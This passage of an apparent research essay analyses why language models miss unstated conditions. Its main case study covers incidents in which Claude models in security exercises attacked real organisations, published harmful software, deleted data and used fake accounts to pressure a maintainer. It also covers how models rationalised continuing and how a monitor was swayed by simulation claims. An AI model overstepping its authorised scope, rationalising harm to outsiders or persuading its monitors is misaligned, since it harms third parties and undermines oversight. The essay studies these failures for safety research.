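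### Which explanation fits best?

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for why many of the models overlook the condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose driving in four of Wunderlich's ten runs, and in one it explained that the car needed to be at the car wash "for this to happen". Given the same prompt in other runs, it recommended walking because the distance was short. The small Qwen models never preferred driving on the original car-wash question, but the goal of washing the car still shifted them towards it. They had learned some association between washing a car and driving, although that is weaker than knowing that the car must be at the car wash. Asking each model in a separate conversation whether a car can be washed while it is parked at home would test for that knowledge more directly.

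A more charitable explanation is that the models interpret an odd question in a way that makes it reasonable. People seldom ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user only wants to check the queue. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which makes sense only if the car is already there. The 28.5% of people who chose walking may have made a similar assumption.

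Most of the models' stated reasons don't support this reading, because they discuss fuel and convenience rather than where the car is. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a reply that counts the time needed to start the car and find a parking spot. The stated reasons may be incomplete, so this evidence isn't conclusive. CORE-100 provides stronger evidence. Human raters agreed on what to do in each of its scenarios, yet GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence constraints. Odd wording may explain some answers to the original question, but it doesn't explain this result well.

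The experiments best fit the explanation that models use a surface shortcut, linking a short distance with walking. The models' preferences follow the distance closely, and their accuracy improves as the distance cue weakens. A model that follows this shortcut may still know that the car has to be at the destination, but not use that knowledge. For models that answer correctly on some runs, there is fairly good evidence of both the shortcut and the unused knowledge. "Outweighed" describes these models' failure better than "not activated", because the goal does affect their preferences.

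Unused knowledge can't explain the opposite error, which is applying a constraint that is absent. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint in CORE-100, but when the constraint was absent, it wrongly applied one in 18% of its answers. Simply giving more weight to such constraints would make a model miss fewer of them but wrongly apply more. The model also has to judge whether a constraint matters in each case.

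### The qualification problem

AI researchers met this difficulty long before language models. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called it the qualification problem. No one can list every condition that an action depends on, because someone can always add another. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken, and they must fit each other.

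Jo connects the car-wash question to the related frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged. Walking to the car wash moves the person but leaves the car where it was.

McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was to have a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. People do this too, and mostly don't check whether the car wash has water before setting out. The difficulty is knowing which of the countless possible conditions to consider. This may be one reason that asking models to list the necessary conditions helped so little. A model can correctly write that a car wash needs a car, but it still has to work out whether that matters to someone who is only going there to buy a gift card.

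## Do agents check their assumptions about where they are acting?

An agent is better able than a chatbot to handle unstated conditions, because it can check them before it acts by asking the user, reading a file or testing a connection. But an agent can also do more harm if it doesn't check. Bad advice about a car wash wastes a few minutes, while an agent that mistakes a company's live database for a practice copy may delete customers' records.

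An environmental assumption is something an agent takes for granted about where it is acting, such as that a system is simulated or that the agent has permission to use it. Ordinary programming work makes it easier to measure whether agents check what they don't know, because researchers can remove information from a task and count the agent's questions.

### Do coding agents notice missing instructions?

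In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to cut the descriptions of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified down to vague summaries, meant to omit information that an expert would need to fix each fault. GPT-4o also played the user, who had the full description and answered the agent's questions.

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then gave them a mixture of full and shortened descriptions, with three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and the strong one said asking was critical to success. A good agent would ask about the shortened descriptions but not the full ones. The table shows how often each model asked.

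| Model | Neutral prompt, shortened | Neutral prompt, full | Strong prompt, shortened | Strong prompt, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not information was missing. Only Sonnet 4 both asked more often when information was missing and less often when it wasn't. Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate prompt, asking questions on 91% of the shortened descriptions and 24% of the full ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger.

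Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under these prompts. But when Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory in another experiment, it asked about six per task and obtained more information than any other model. It could therefore ask useful questions, but this doesn't show that it could tell when it needed to, because it had to ask regardless.

Asking the user questions helped every model. Models fixed up to 74% more faults than when they worked from the summary alone, and Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Some of the benefit may not carry over to real work, because the simulated user also had information about which files needed changing and may have been more cooperative than a busy person.

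An agent can sometimes find missing information itself, so not asking isn't always a mistake. Sonnet 4 explored the code extensively when it couldn't ask questions, and when it could, it tended to explore first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. The experiment on encouragement counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it would have missed questions that came after a longer investigation. However, the summaries left out more technical detail than real vague reports usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

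A later paper, *Asking What Matters* (2026), measures how much different kinds of missing information affect an agent's success, to find which questions are worth a user's time. It uses the results to design training that rewards helpful questions.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

An agent may also need to judge whether its actions have real consequences. Safety researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. That result is reassuring about real use only if the models would behave the same way outside a test.

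Recent models appear to suspect more often that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

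A model may also act on an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes results from a system card, the report Anthropic publishes about a new model. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in recorded tests, and an AI judge scored how far a sense of being tested had shaped the model's choices. The score reached the threshold for affecting a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how these suspicions changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether they made it better or worse.

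These figures also can't measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, because every record came from a test. Measuring that would require records of real use as well.

An agent that recognises it is being tested may still be acting on real systems. In 2026, several Claude models correctly treated their task as an exercise but attacked real organisations while trying to complete it.

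### The four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs.

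That search had missed some runs with internet access. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or greater severity.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, a player tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its public products.

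| Model | What happened | How the model described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An unreleased research model | After its practice target shut down, it broke into an unrelated company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
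| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | After its practice target became unreachable, it entered an outsider's system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Mythos 5's software probably did less harm, since Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that were testing new software in isolation.

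Security exercises often include realistic details, so the models had some reason to think that a convincing company website might be fake. But Mythos 5 did things that an exercise would be unlikely to require, such as looking for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that it couldn't finish, and tried to stop, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from ending the task. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the others, although the model hardly thought about whether it might be harming outsiders.

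### Judgements during the run and when asked

Anthropic compared what the models wrote unprompted in their chains of thought with their answers to questions. It either gave a separate copy of the model a single piece of evidence without the rest of the run and asked about it, or paused a recorded run and added a question, with everything before it still in context.

| Model | Judgement | Unprompted | When asked |
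|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | This evidence comes from a real system | 1% | 79%, by copies that saw each item alone |
| Research model | This evidence comes from a real system | 31% | 66%, by copies that saw each item alone |
| Opus 4.7 | I may not have permission | Questioned ownership or permission in 1.5% of re-runs | 0% said they had no permission at first; 100% conceded it after a second question |
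| Early Opus 4.6 | These systems may have nothing to do with the exercise | Raised in 1% of its reasoning passages | 0% said this was most likely |

#### Mythos 5

During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet only three times. It described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for 27%. Even excluding the evidence it didn't address, it identified only about 1.5% as real. Anthropic describes the three cases as 1% of all actions, but the run had nearly 1,900 actions, so the percentage seems to be based on only about 270 of them.

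The separate copies had an easier task in one respect, because Anthropic asked them directly whether each item was real or simulated. They also hadn't seen the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts this statement should be somewhat sceptical of a single sign of the real internet.

That scepticism should weaken as the signs accumulate. Suppose each sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A model that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation should be 96% sure after one sign, but only 28% sure after four independent ones. These numbers are invented, and the actual signs weren't fully independent, but the prompt alone is a weak reason to dismiss nearly all the evidence in a long run.

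The 79% would be more informative alongside the copies' answers about simulated systems. If they also said "real" when they saw output from those systems, their answers would show a general leaning toward "real" rather than an ability to tell the difference.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 briefly reached the right conclusion unprompted. It wrote that protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the software there would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

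Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility changed greatly:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to publishing the software | About 88% at the peak |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
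| After the first compaction, including when it published the software | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction | About 40%, settling at about 30% |

The model made fewer admissions as signs of the real internet accumulated, whereas it should have made more if the evidence determined its answers. Admissions partly recovered just after the second compaction had summarised earlier parts of the run, so the model's own earlier text may have influenced its answers. But they fell to near zero after the first compaction, so shortening the context doesn't reliably restore the model's doubts.

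Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). It sometimes estimated the chance of real harm, for example at 10%. When Anthropic then asked the model why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

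#### The research model

The unreleased model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate its surroundings. After its practice target shut down, it ran tests and wrote at length about whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

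During these tests, it identified 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on 7%. When it chose between real and simulated, it chose real 45% of the time. That is closer than 31% to the separate copies' 66%, but still lower. Anthropic's figures for the two models also aren't directly comparable, because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was considering the question.

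When questioned during the run, the model at all but a few points still wrongly answered that its targets weren't real outside systems. Anthropic also asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that a target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it did. Its answers and actions may be consistent, since a model can sincerely refuse to attack real systems while wrongly thinking that these ones are fake.

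When Anthropic suggested to the model that its reasoning had been biased, the model at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. The question described the supposed bias in detail, so some of the agreement may reflect a tendency to accept criticism. Newer Claude models given the same recorded runs more often acknowledged that the systems were real.

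#### Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website and the name matched. It did this even though it wrote that the website and its users were real, and it said yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was a real business. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

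Asking Opus 4.7 directly whether it had permission didn't correct the assumption. In 75% of cases it said it was authorised, and in the rest it was unsure. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. In one exchange it first put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, then said it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached a real system.

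The second question helped the model a lot. It asked for a specific source of permission and, in the published example, what the model should do if it couldn't name one. Researchers could test how much the wording influenced the answer by asking the same question in an exercise where a real company had given permission. If the model still conceded, it would be responding to the pressure of the question rather than the facts.

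Opus 4.7's confidence depended on how Anthropic asked. When another question gave it three explanations for the system, it assigned an average probability of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. By that estimate, it had about a one-in-four chance of attacking an outsider, which is far too high to proceed without checking.

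Asking didn't help with the early Opus 4.6. It always said that it was authorised. Most often it said that the systems had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that they belonged to a real organisation taking part. This is an exception to the pattern in the other three cases, although Anthropic studied this incident less thoroughly and didn't report showing the evidence to separate copies.

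All these percentages also depend on AI graders, which classified many of the models' statements. Anthropic's researchers checked only samples of the results, and they are more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Modest grading errors can't explain the difference between 1% and 79%, but smaller differences, such as that between 13% and 27%, deserve more caution.

### How Anthropic changed its account

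In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, a model's own behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been trying to complete their assigned task and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

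On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a deeper analysis was under way. In the September report, it withdrew the earlier interpretation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from their statements alone. It identified two alignment problems. The first was biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively in a way that favoured continuing what they were already doing. The second was recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

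The research model's decision to stop was also weaker evidence of progress than it had seemed. Anthropic used resampling, which restarts a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, and the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs.

The July report already contained some of the evidence for the revised view. It described how Mythos 5 had recognised the danger and then convinced itself otherwise. The new analysis added the comparisons with separate copies and the answers at different points in the run. Anthropic still maintains that the models never tried to hide their actions and pursued no goal beyond the exercise. It considers the incidents more serious than the behaviour it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment.

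Independent investigations matter because Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its models. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

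As of mid-November 2026, METR doesn't seem to have published findings on the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a different assessment and relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation.

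Another incident provides some evidence from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August that agents in its security tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" (AISI's *Incident Report*). The model, Mythos 5, went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened.

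TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that AISI found a similar pattern in Mythos 5's reasoning. The model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and it rarely considered the harm it might cause. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of Irregular's exercises, but this finding adds evidence about only one of the four models.

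## Is the failure to check a case of an unused skill?

During its run, Mythos 5 identified about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems, while separate copies identified 79% when Anthropic showed them each item alone. This looks like an unused skill, because the model could recognise real systems but rarely did so during the run, possibly because nothing in the task prompted it to check. The goal of a capture-the-flag exercise is to find a hidden item, and players aren't asked to establish who owns each computer along the way.

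Anthropic's experiments with edited records of the runs support the unused-skill explanation well for Opus 4.7 and partly for Mythos 5. The explanation fits the unreleased research model poorly, because that model did check and reached the wrong conclusion.

### Five explanations and what they predict

There are at least five reasons an agent could attack a real system during an exercise. Several could apply to the same run, but for each reason, something different should make the model stop.

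| Explanation | What went wrong | What should stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncued check | Nothing in the task prompted the model to ask whose system it was using | Raising the question, without giving the answer |
| Trusted prompt | The model reasonably relied on the false statement that it had no internet access | Enough evidence that the statement is false |
| Biased reasoning | The model considered the question but read the evidence in a way that let it continue | Removing its reason to continue, for example by letting it end the task without penalty |
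| Momentum | The model's earlier steps made similar steps more likely | A fresh start, or an instruction with few steps after it |
| Low weight on harm | The model recognised possible harm but gave the task priority | A prohibition or certainty of harm, but not a warning that harm is possible |

The simplest kind of unused skill is a check that the model can do but doesn't, because nothing in the task prompts it to. A model may also notice the danger but give it less weight than the task. Trusting a false statement in the prompt is different, because even a model with excellent judgement could make that mistake if it had good reason to believe the statement.

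Momentum and biased reasoning are hard to separate. A language model continues text, so a long record of attacks may make another attack more likely even if the model never argues for it. Biased reasoning involves an argument, such as the claim that a genuine security certificate is a convincing fake. Anthropic suspects momentum also contributed to the biased arguments.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

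To test what caused the attacks, the researchers used resampling, adding a piece of evidence or an instruction before each restart. An AI grader then judged whether the model still took the harmful action. When a test lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems.

Opus 4.7 had already described its target as a real company's website, so Anthropic didn't expect more proof that the site was real to change its behaviour. In one set of re-runs, the researchers added a WHOIS record (a public listing for a web address) showing that the business was years old. In others, they added a notice from the company's system refusing access, or a message from the operator forbidding it.

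| Added to the run | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| WHOIS record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice refusing access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per condition, which would make the first two totals 33 and 32 runs. That sample is too small to rule out a modest effect from the WHOIS record. But the notice would have cut the total from 33 runs to 11, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

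The results are consistent with the model being able to check whether it had permission, but not doing so without a cue. The notice drew attention to permission, which the model had rarely questioned in its reasoning, and after that the model mostly left the website alone. If the model had simply given harm too little weight, a notice it could easily have ignored should have made less difference.

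However, the notice contained the answer as well as raising the question. A stricter test would add a neutral instruction, such as "find out who owns each system before you connect to it". Opus 4.7 might still have gone wrong, because a direct question about permission hadn't corrected it. It hadn't looked for a specific source of permission.

The false statement in the prompt may also have contributed. Anthropic said in July that most of its security evaluations have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. In a closed network, anything the model can reach is probably part of the exercise, so inferring permission from access would usually be correct. But Opus 4.7 kept making this inference after recognising a real website, even though the website was evidence that the network might not be closed.

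### Mythos 5 and the evidence it set aside

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from two points. At action 58, it was exploring what it could reach and had done nothing harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to publishing harmful software on PyPI, the public site that most Python programs are installed from. The researchers added technical details, such as certificate information, that made the environment look either more real or more simulated.

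Adding signs of a real system at action 67 raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of re-runs, whatever the researchers added. In one re-run the model wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

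This is evidence against trust in the prompt as the main explanation. If the model went ahead because it believed the statement about internet access, it should have become more cautious when that belief weakened. It is also evidence against the explanation that the model didn't check at this stage because nothing cued it to, since it was now considering whether the target was real and carried on anyway.

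The natural alternative explanation seems to be that the model gave little weight to harm, but another result complicates this. After some of these re-runs, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both starting points, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases after signs of a real system, 10% when the researchers added nothing, and 3% after signs of a simulation. The difference between 17% and 10% is within the margin of error. The model had become much more willing to write that its target might be real, but it still usually denied that anyone could be affected. It may have acted on that denial, which would be a failure of reasoning as well as of priorities.

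How much doubt should stop an agent depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the target is real, H the harm of attacking a real system, and B the benefit of completing the exercise if the target is simulated. Suppose that attacking a real system has no benefit. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, or:

H / B < (1 − p) / p

At action 81, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. At 5%, going ahead is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. At 2% the limit is 49 times, and at 1% it is 99 times. The model had received no new evidence, so the lower estimate looks like a justification for continuing. The model also pointed out that its next step was only to register an account. But breaking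 into a stranger's computer could easily be more than 99 times as bad as failing a test, so even the lower estimate didn't justify its overall plan.

Adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and not a copy had a much stronger effect. Mythos 5 then never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So it didn't ignore real harm altogether, but it behaved as though it could continue unless it was certain the host was real.

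### A plain statement that did not work

Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where it submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) published its investigation in October, alongside a separate analysis by Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that telling the model clearly that its target was a real person outside the evaluation didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model often acknowledged the risks and attacked anyway.

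Giving little weight to harm would explain those results better than any missing cue would. The results also limit what the PyPI experiment can show, because a plain statement stopped the original plan in one incident but not in the other. The effect may depend on the statement's wording and position, and on how far the attack has already gone.

A model can recognise that a system is real and still misjudge who is using it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise.

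Anthropic found the same error when it built a simulated version of its own incidents. In about a quarter of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, the model described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. In the rest of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. A model that checks only whether a website is real would miss the first error, much as Opus 4.7 overlooked whether it had permission.

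### Do earlier steps carry a model along?

Anthropic tested momentum by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers placed it either right before Mythos 5's next decision or a few model turns earlier.

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

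Most of the decline came after a single turn, in both the research model and Opus 4.7. This is the best evidence for momentum, because the instruction stays the same and only the amount the model has done since then varies.

The decline has two other possible explanations. Models may give more weight to recent text, whoever wrote it. Placing the reminder earlier may also leave a record of the model ignoring it, which could suggest that the rule doesn't apply. Researchers could test both explanations by separating the reminder from the decision with either unrelated text of the same length or steps that obey the reminder. If models still stopped about 90% of the time in both cases, the harmful steps themselves would be the likely cause.

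Earlier steps don't affect every model equally. When Anthropic gave several models the record of Mythos 5's run up to action 67, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time. In the GitHub case, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The other models were continuing steps they hadn't taken, which may have made stopping easier.

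The original AISI tests also suggest that Mythos 5 was unusual. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If AISI counted runs the same way Anthropic did, nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among the other 79.

But newer models don't reliably avoid this failure, and a model that stops in one setting may carry on in another. On the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the attack on neighbouring systems began, while Mythos 5.1 held back about three quarters of the time.

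### The research model that checked

The lack of a cue to check can't explain the research model's main mistake, because telling it to check would have added little. The model had already used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and it still concluded, as it did in most replays, that it was in a replica.

The evidence was mixed. One certificate matched the published fingerprint of a genuine authority, which suggested the real internet. But a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered much too fast for a real connection through its proxy. The missing folder, the fast reply and the false statement in the prompt made a simulation more plausible than it was for Mythos 5.

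The model still seems to have favoured the answer that let it continue, since separate copies classified much more of the same evidence as real. Anthropic then told the model that it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason to think the environment had failed. The model ended the task within four turns in every re-run that started near the point where it discovered that its target was gone, and within ten turns in 40% of re-runs that started during its debate about the internet.

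This is what we would expect if the model's reasoning were biased, since the way out removed much of its reason to continue. The lower rate at the later point also fits momentum. However, the new instructions mentioned that the environment might fail, which could have helped the model understand why its target had disappeared. A better comparison would mention possible failures in both conditions but offer the way out in only one.

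When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked those targets, so its judgement could affect its actions. But it continued the task, always searching next for other targets that might be simulated.

Replays from the point where the model originally recognised a real company and stopped provide similar evidence. The model stopped again in 5.5% of these replays, but in none when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model always stopped when the opening said the company was real, never stopped when it said the internet was simulated, and stopped 14% of the time when it was neutral. Adding even neutral text can therefore raise the rate, but not nearly enough to explain the rise to 100%.

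Low weight on harm therefore explains the research model's behavior less well than it explains Mythos 5's. The research model stopped once it had clearly stated in its reasoning that the target was real. Its main failure was in inferring this from mixed evidence.

### A two-by-two experiment

The contrast between Mythos 5 and its separate copies can't show how much a missing cue mattered, because the copies received a direct question and also saw each item without its context. Either change alone could have produced the whole gap.

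A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of the two changes. Researchers would show the model the same evidence with or without the rest of the run, and either ask whether the evidence was real or leave the model to raise the question itself. The first and last columns of the table contain the rates that Anthropic measured, and the middle columns contain idealised predictions.

| What makes the difference | Full run, not asked | Full run, asked | Item alone, not asked | Item alone, asked |
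|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1% | 79% | 1% | 79% |
| Only removing the context | 1% | 1% | 79% | 79% |
| Either change is enough | 1% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Both changes are necessary | 1% | 1% | 1% | 79% |

Anthropic's questions to Mythos 5 during its run partly fill the second column, although they were about possible harm rather than particular pieces of evidence. Soon after the model committed to its plan, a question usually led it to acknowledge possible real effects, but by the time it published the software, a question almost never did. A missing cue could explain the early failure, but something in the context must have contributed to the later one.

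The third column would need care because an isolated piece of computer output gives a model little reason to comment on where it came from. Researchers could give the model a harmless task, such as summarising the output, and record whether it mentions that the system is real.

If context turned out to matter, researchers could restore one part at a time. Adding only the false statement about internet access would test whether the model failed to check because it trusted the prompt. They could test for momentum by adding the earlier steps without that statement. To test for biased reasoning, they could show the full run but say that the task was already complete, so the model would have nothing to gain by calling the system simulated.

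Each version should include output from systems that really were simulated, to detect a general tendency to judge systems "real". Researchers should also record what Mythos 5 does next, because its statements about its target could change while its actions stay the same. They should use evidence from many separate runs, since hundreds of items from a single run share the same history.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

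Models' internal activity might show whether they were sincerely mistaken. If that activity represented a system as real while the models called it simulated in their written reasoning, biased reasoning would be a more likely explanation. Anthropic looked for such mismatches with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes internal activity in words, and the template lens (T-lens) measures how closely that activity resembles the average activity before a particular word.

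When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens detected uncertainty words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The NLA indicated that something was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated page from the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one.

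Anthropic rightly calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. NLAs can invent details, and 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool also describes practice systems as real. "Real" might also refer to a working web page rather than the whole environment.

The NLA's descriptions showed stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. But a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was writing, since the model was arguing that its environment was simulated.

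The NLA found such signs in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then continued. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model recognised a real target and stopped, but this second group may be very small. If it contained only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model didn't continue, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no sign even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

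A reliable signal still wouldn't show that the model used the information. To test whether it did, researchers could directly strengthen the activity that the NLA describes as "real" and see whether Mythos 5 stopped its attack. Li and colleagues also changed activity directly in their test of the hidden constraint.

### Limits of the edited runs

Editing a recorded run gives better evidence about causes than asking a model to explain itself. But the model still continues from most of the original run, which may already contain harmful steps, so the results can show what would stop an attack under way but not how often a model would begin one under a better prompt.

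In the longer tests, a Claude model also wrote the replies from outside systems, so a tested model that noticed something artificial in them would be right to suspect a simulation. Anthropic faced the same problem in its full simulations of the incidents, where models did severe harm only when they described at least part of the situation as fake.

The rates also depend on what the researchers count as a harmful action. In the comparison between models, Mythos 5 went ahead on its next turn in about 77% of replays from action 67. In the experiment with added evidence, it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of unedited re-runs, even though each re-run lasted five turns. The two experiments seem to define harmful actions differently, so only rates from the same experiment can safely be compared.

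The reasoning that AI graders read may also persuade them. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's claims about being in a simulation, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed. This monitor wasn't the grader in the experiments, but a grader that read the same reasoning could make similar mistakes. Comparing conditions reduces the problem only if the edits don't also change how persuasive the reasoning is. Large effects on plainly visible actions, such as the fall from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7, deserve more confidence than small differences in what a model seems to believe.

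### Comparison with overlooked constraints in single questions

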